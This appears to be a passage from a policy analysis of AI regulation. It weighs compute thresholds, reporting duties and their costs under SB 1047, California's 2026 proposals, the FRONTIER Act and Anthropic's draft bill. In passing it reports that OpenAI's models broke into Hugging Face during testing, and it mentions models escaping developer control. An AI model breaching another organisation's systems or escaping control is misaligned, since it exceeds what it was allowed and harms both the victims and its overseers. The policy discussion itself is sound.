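OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face hack, and the duty would apply even if no one had been injured.

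Arnold and Llerena go further and would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. Their principle is much the same as Heim and Koessler's, that a light duty can cover more cases. A short notice takes a developer little effort, so a few unnecessary ones do little harm. But if reports often led to investigations, a wider definition would add to the expected burden, and California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into this hack. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems.

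### Three objections

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk to base policy on, and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the link between compute and risk is weak, but reply that Hooker overlooks the modest job they want thresholds to do. A threshold can be useful even if it often flags harmless models, as long as somebody checks a flagged model before imposing heavier requirements.

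This deals with false alarms better than with missed models, which never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually. Reasoning methods brought sudden compute savings in 2024, and Hooker's warning that thresholds would become obsolete has held up better than their forecast. Transformer suggested that laws could adapt by counting reinforcement learning, as California's now does, but counting it can't compensate for methods that need fewer operations.

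Cohere objects that thresholds can draw safety staff away from more immediate risks, and Heim and Koessler's framework answers only part of this objection. Rules on discrimination, copyright and liability would still apply to models of any size, but they can't increase the number of safety researchers. The objection is therefore strongest against a threshold that triggers months of evaluation. A regulator could reduce the problem by releasing a developer from further work once early tests find little risk. As a developer, Cohere also has a commercial interest in keeping these duties light.

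Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group for the report by Ziosi and colleagues and now works at OpenAI, accepts compute thresholds for light, temporary duties but not for costly ones. His position is close to Heim and Koessler's rule and fits the break-even calculations. A duty that costs $1 million affects only developers near the threshold, and if it expires in two years, few laboratories will reorganise their research to avoid it. Ball and Heim and Koessler disagree about the duties between the lightest and the most costly. Heim and Koessler would let compute trigger evaluations and some precautions, which can cost far more than a notification. Ball's test permits the European duties only if €1 million or €6 million doesn't count as costly, and the answer differs between Google and a startup.

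### Other ways to decide who is covered

Legislators could base the reporting duties on something other than compute. Each alternative would change what a developer has to give up to stay exempt.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it could do to stay below | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Train a smaller model | Favours methods that need less compute |
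| Cost of one training run | Before training, roughly | Find cheaper chips or methods | Similar to compute |
| Total spending on AI research | Each year | Spend less on research as a whole | Little reason to favour one method |
| Revenue | After each year | Sell less | Almost none |
| Tested capability | After some training | Weaken the model, or test it less | May discourage dangerous abilities, or testing |

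A revenue threshold gives developers very little reason to stay small. Suppose a duty costs $1 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The company would give up at most $5 million in revenue to avoid the duty, so with a threshold of $500 million, only companies that would otherwise take in between $500 million and $505 million would keep their revenue below it. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the duty by splitting up a company.

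But California combines revenue with compute, so its revenue test spares small companies while large ones still have an incentive to train below 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test alone would remove that incentive, but the law would then cover supermarkets and oil companies unless it had some other way to identify AI developers. It would also miss a well-funded laboratory that had nothing to sell yet.

A threshold based on total research spending comes closer to identifying the companies that should report. It would count spending on experiments, pre-training, post-training and distillation. Moving money between these wouldn't take a company below the threshold, so the reporting duty would no longer favour one line of research over another. A company could still get below it by spending less overall or classifying some costs differently, and a developer that cheaply distilled somebody else's model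 would probably not have to report.

A threshold based on the cost of a single training run, as in New York's original bill, has few of these advantages. A fall in chip prices can exempt a model from the law without making it any safer.

Capability tests remove the incentive that worries critics of compute thresholds, which is to avoid the law by training with less compute. Two models that can do the same dangerous things both fall under the law, however much compute each took to train. A developer could still deliberately make its model worse at designing weapons, but that would serve the law's purpose.

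But the developer can also lower the score without making the model much safer. Heim and Koessler point out that benchmark results are easier to adjust this way than compute is. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

Legislators could require minimum tests, but they would then have to decide which models to test, and compute is still one of the few things a developer knows in advance. This is why Transformer favours combining the measures. It describes versions of SB 1047 that took this approach, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", and covered a model if its training used enough compute, cost enough money or produced abilities similar to those of a model above the compute threshold.

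Combining tests works better when meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the reporting duties. A developer that halves its compute but keeps the same abilities is then still covered, so it has less to gain from the cut. If the developer must meet every test, as with California's thresholds for compute and revenue, it can escape the duties through whichever test is easiest to avoid.

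## Which heavier duties would change the answer?

A three-month wait for approval before each release could lead a large developer to stay below a compute threshold, even if it wanted a run several times larger. Most of the heavier duties that lawmakers have proposed would have much less effect. Some would cost a few million dollars, and others would apply regardless of compute, so developers could not avoid them by using less.

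The effect depends on the kind of burden as well as its size. A company can reuse much of what a fixed sum pays for, such as a safety framework. A delay recurs with every release and costs more as revenue grows. A company can price the risk of a block like any other expected cost, but it can't pay to exceed a cap.

The estimates in this section use the break-even model, with compute priced at $14 million for 10^25 FLOP and $140 million for 10^26, and again treat one euro as one dollar. Nobody has measured what the proposed duties would cost, so the sums and probabilities used for them are assumptions.

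### SB 1047

California's vetoed bill would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to use average market prices, so a general fall in prices would have exempted some models but a cheap contract wouldn't have. If an H100 rented for $1 an hour, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would effectively have risen to that level.

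Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. From 2026 the developer also needed an outside audit every year, and a senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

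The bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers didn't need an official's approval before release, but a developer that found such a risk would have had to fix or shelve a model it had already paid to train.

Suppose the fixed work cost $5 million and there was a 2% chance of shelving a model at a loss of $500 million. The expected cost would be $15 million, enough to keep developers below the threshold if they wanted up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With a 20% chance, the expected cost would be $105 million, enough to keep them below it if they wanted up to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The audits and protocols would have mattered much less than how often developers expected their models to fail.

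### California's new proposals

California's November 2026 recommendations go further than SB 1047 in some ways. The Governor's announcement proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them set their own. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

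The announcement doesn't tie these proposals to a compute threshold. If the standards cover all AI companies, a developer couldn't avoid them by training a smaller model. But legislators would still have to decide which models need the most testing, and might reuse SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

In that case, the cost would depend on whether testing interrupts training. If developers had to test in three rounds, during training, before release and after it, they would need three internal and three external evaluations plus documentation. These would cost about €3.5 million at the prices The Future Society estimated for a model of 10^26 FLOP, which would hold back developers who wanted up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But if a run of that size normally takes 100 days, its chips cost about $1.4 million a day, and a two-week pause would waste $20 million unless the company had other work for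 them. That would hold back developers who wanted up to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The state's power to shut down models adds a financial risk. If a shutdown would cost a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected cost is $10 million. Staying below the threshold avoids that cost only if the state can't shut down smaller models too.

A cap on recursive self-improvement would change research directly, since it would restrict a way of doing research. It wouldn't necessarily favour smaller training runs, and it could slow the search for efficient methods if laboratories were relying on AI to find them.

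California has already enacted two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says the laws put California alongside Connecticut and Virginia in having state-recognised AI auditing. The laws mainly regulate auditors, so by themselves they give a developer little reason to cut compute, but they do prepare for mandatory audits. The registry might make audits cheaper by helping new auditors find customers, or more expensive by excluding those that don't meet the standards.

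### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the main bipartisan bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. These duties include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments.

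These are mostly fixed costs. If they came to $5 million and began at 10^26 FLOP, they would discourage developers who wanted to use up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP from crossing that threshold. Because the bill sets its tiers by developer size, a large company would gain less from shrinking one model. The bill would also replace state laws on frontier AI, so a company would prepare one set of documents instead of three.

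The FRONTIER Act's duties may grow before it passes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules would mostly add the fixed cost of secure test systems, which a careful laboratory would want anyway. But Congress has been slow. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

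Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. Semafor reported that he planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Senator Ted Cruz was working with two colleagues on a narrower bill about biological and nuclear threats. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November article in Reason magazine.

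This is a cap, and it would change research more than any reporting duty could. But the ban depends on a system's properties, so a developer couldn't avoid it by producing the same system with less compute. Jared Kaplan's warning about limits on pre-training loss applies instead to a law that caps one input while developers can turn to others.

### The argument over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposals led to the sharpest public argument about where to set a compute threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. The rules would apply only to developers that both train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

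A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that it had followed its safety framework, and have an independent evaluator review its risk assessments. It would also run a security programme and test its own defences. The regulatory framework includes several ways to stop a dangerous model. For example, an agency could bar a developer from deploying more covered models until the developer had corrected a violation, such as a missing evaluation.

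Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. David Sacks attacked it the next day in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. He granted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November, in the remarks that EconoTimes reported.

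Heavier duties mostly wouldn't change the answer, because the size test in Anthropic's framework exempts smaller companies. A startup with $60 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $42 million, and still be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the tests together capture only a small number of companies. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft legislation as a translation of the framework, which suggests it has a similar test.

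However, Cimino's public reply didn't make this point. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply, which addresses four criticisms, none about startups and most from people who wanted a stronger bill.

Sacks's word "eventually" is still partly justified, because if the startup's revenue tripled each year, it would reach $540 million in two years and lose its exemption. Companies just past the size limit would have the most reason to avoid the compute threshold. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue wants to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the duties would cost it $10 million. Its break-even burden is only $5.4 million, so it would do better to stay below 10^25 FLOP. To escape the duties, a company as large as Anthropic would have to keep every model below that threshold, which would cost it far more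 than $10 million.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. A company can be liable for a small model as well as a large one, so liability avoids the threshold problem. But it works mainly after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback when the feared harm is a catastrophe. Sacks has also mocked Anthropic's approach as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in the Fortune column *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

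#### How easily could the government block a model?

Safety advocates complained that the draft was too weak, nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent. The possible harm would have to meet the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

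Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers would then have lower compliance costs and less reason to avoid the threshold, but only because the audits would find less.

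Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Cimino said that the power to block needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never used it. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

Making it easier to block models would also increase avoidance, unless models below the threshold could be blocked too. If a block would cost a developer $1 billion, a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $10 million, and a 10% chance has an expected cost of $100 million. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the $10 million cost would keep developers below it if they wanted to use up to 2.4 times that much compute, and the $100 million cost would do so if they wanted up to 6.8 times as much.

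The government can already act without such a law. Wheatley (2026) reported that the White House forced Anthropic to disable new frontier models in June 2026 after an abrupt export ban. So developers already face some risk that the government will block their models, and a statute with clear limits might reduce that risk.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Kind of cost | Reason to stay below a compute threshold |
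|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | Fixed sum; risk of shelving a model | Modest, unless models often fail |
| California's 2026 recommendations | All AI companies, for the baseline standards | Fixed sum; possible pauses; risk of shutdown; possible cap | None, unless legislators add a threshold |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and verifiers | Fixed sum, mostly for auditors | Little or none |
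| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Mostly a fixed sum | Small, because size sets the tiers |
| Anthropic's framework | Large developers with models above 10^25 FLOP | Fixed sum; risk of a block | Strongest just past the size limit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems with banned traits | Cap | None from the ban on traits |

### What would a three-month wait cost?

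As their sponsors describe them, none of these proposals requires developers to wait a set time for approval of every large model. Such a rule would be the clearest case of a duty heavy enough to change research.

A developer with $25 billion in annual revenue, about Anthropic's level in early 2026, takes in $6.25 billion a quarter. If the review begins only when the model is finished, and the company loses profit equal to 5% of a quarter's revenue because customers postpone purchases or go elsewhere during the wait, the delay costs it about $312 million, compared with $1 million for a filing.

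A small developer with $40 million in annual revenue takes in about $10 million a quarter. If it also lost 5% of that, the wait would cost it $500,000, less than the filing. But a startup's new model may be most of its business. If it lost half a quarter's revenue, or $5 million, and paid another $5 million to staff who couldn't do much until the model was on sale, the wait would cost it $10 million.

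The table gives the largest ideal run that each cost would keep below a threshold, as a multiple of that threshold.

| Duty | Cost | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, either developer | $1 million | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Wait, large developer losing 1% of a quarter's revenue | $62 million | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Wait, large developer losing 5% | $312 million | 13 | 3.8 |
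| Wait, small developer losing 5% | $500,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Wait, small developer with one main product | $10 million | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The large developer has more reason to avoid the wait, although it can afford it more easily. Waiting costs it $312 million, about 1% of its annual revenue, while the startup's $10 million cost is a quarter of its revenue. But both pay the same price for compute, so avoiding the larger cost justifies giving up a much larger run. If the startup runs out of cash while waiting, however, it may never release the model.

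The result depends on the 5% figure, which is a guess. The large developer would also risk its lead by training a smaller model. A 5% chance of losing $1 billion in business would lower the multiple at 10^26 from 3.8 to 3.5. The wait would have to cost nearly 8% of a quarter's revenue to keep a run as large as Grok-3's below the 10^26 threshold.

The wait would also change the reward for efficiency research. Halving the compute of a run just above 10^26 FLOP saves about $70 million, and avoiding the wait saves another $312 million, more than four times as much. For the startup, halving a run just above 10^25 FLOP saves $7 million, and avoiding the wait saves another $10 million. Both laboratories would have good reason to choose research projects by how likely they are to get a model under the threshold.

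Growth in planned compute would weaken this incentive, though more slowly than it weakens the incentive to avoid a filing. A developer that wanted 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP this year would want 19 × 10^26 next year if its plans grew as fast as frontier compute. The wait would then have to cost about $5.3 billion to keep the developer below the threshold.

Regulators could cut the cost by starting their review during training. If only two weeks of the three-month review remained when the model was ready, the large developer would lose $48 million instead of $312 million, and the multiple at 10^26 would fall to 1.9. But reviewers would be examining an unfinished model and might miss abilities that appear in post-training. They could also take longer than planned to review an unfamiliar model, as the FDA has with the first medical devices of a new kind.

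### Designs that reduce avoidance

Legislators who want heavier duties could spread them across several compute thresholds. If a law imposes duties that cost $10 million at 10^25 FLOP, it holds back developers who want up to 2.4 times that much compute, and those who want the most cut their runs by 58%. If the law instead imposes $1 million of duties at 10^25 and another $9 million at 10^26, each step holds back only developers who want up to 1.4 times its threshold, and none of them cuts its run by more than 30%.

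Steps weaken oversight of the models that fall between them. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would face $1 million of duties instead of $10 million, so if it were dangerous, the regulator might have only a short form to judge it by. Steps also create more thresholds for developers to stay just below, and small cuts in compute are hard to detect. The EU allows developers' compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30%, about as much as the largest cut in this example.

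The duties could also depend on the company instead of the model. A covered developer would then gain nothing by shrinking one model, but the law may make it test many harmless ones. Suppose a company releases two models at 10^26 FLOP and 20 at 10^24. At The Future Society's prices, internal and external evaluations of the two large models would cost about €2.1 million. Evaluating the 20 small ones would add €9.3 million.

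Anthropic's framework partly avoids this expense. A covered developer would discuss all the models it offers to outsiders, including small ones, in its risk report. But it would need a new system card, a detailed account of a model's tests and risks, only for a covered model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. This saves work on minor releases, but someone has to judge what counts as "materially" more capable. The framework also keeps the 10^25 threshold, so a company that keeps all its models below it would still avoid these duties.

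A law could also count compute according to a model's origin. SB 1047 partly did this by treating copies of a covered model, including some fine-tuned copies, as its derivatives. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A company that published its weights might have to answer for copies it no longer controlled, which could discourage open releases.

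The bill's rule didn't cover ordinary distillation, because a distilled model isn't a copy of its teacher. A stricter rule would add the teacher's compute to the student's, so developers could no longer use distillation to stay below the threshold. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then count as 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP and be covered in California, New York and Illinois.

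This rule would be expensive for harmless models. If a company distilled ten small models for phones from one large teacher, evaluating all ten would cost about €4.6 million at The Future Society's prices. The rule would also be hard to apply when the teacher belonged to another company, since few developers publish their training compute and a startup might have no way to find it out. Legislators could count only teachers that the developer had trained itself. That would be much easier to check, but it would exempt the companies that gain the most from distillation, those that learn from their rivals' models.
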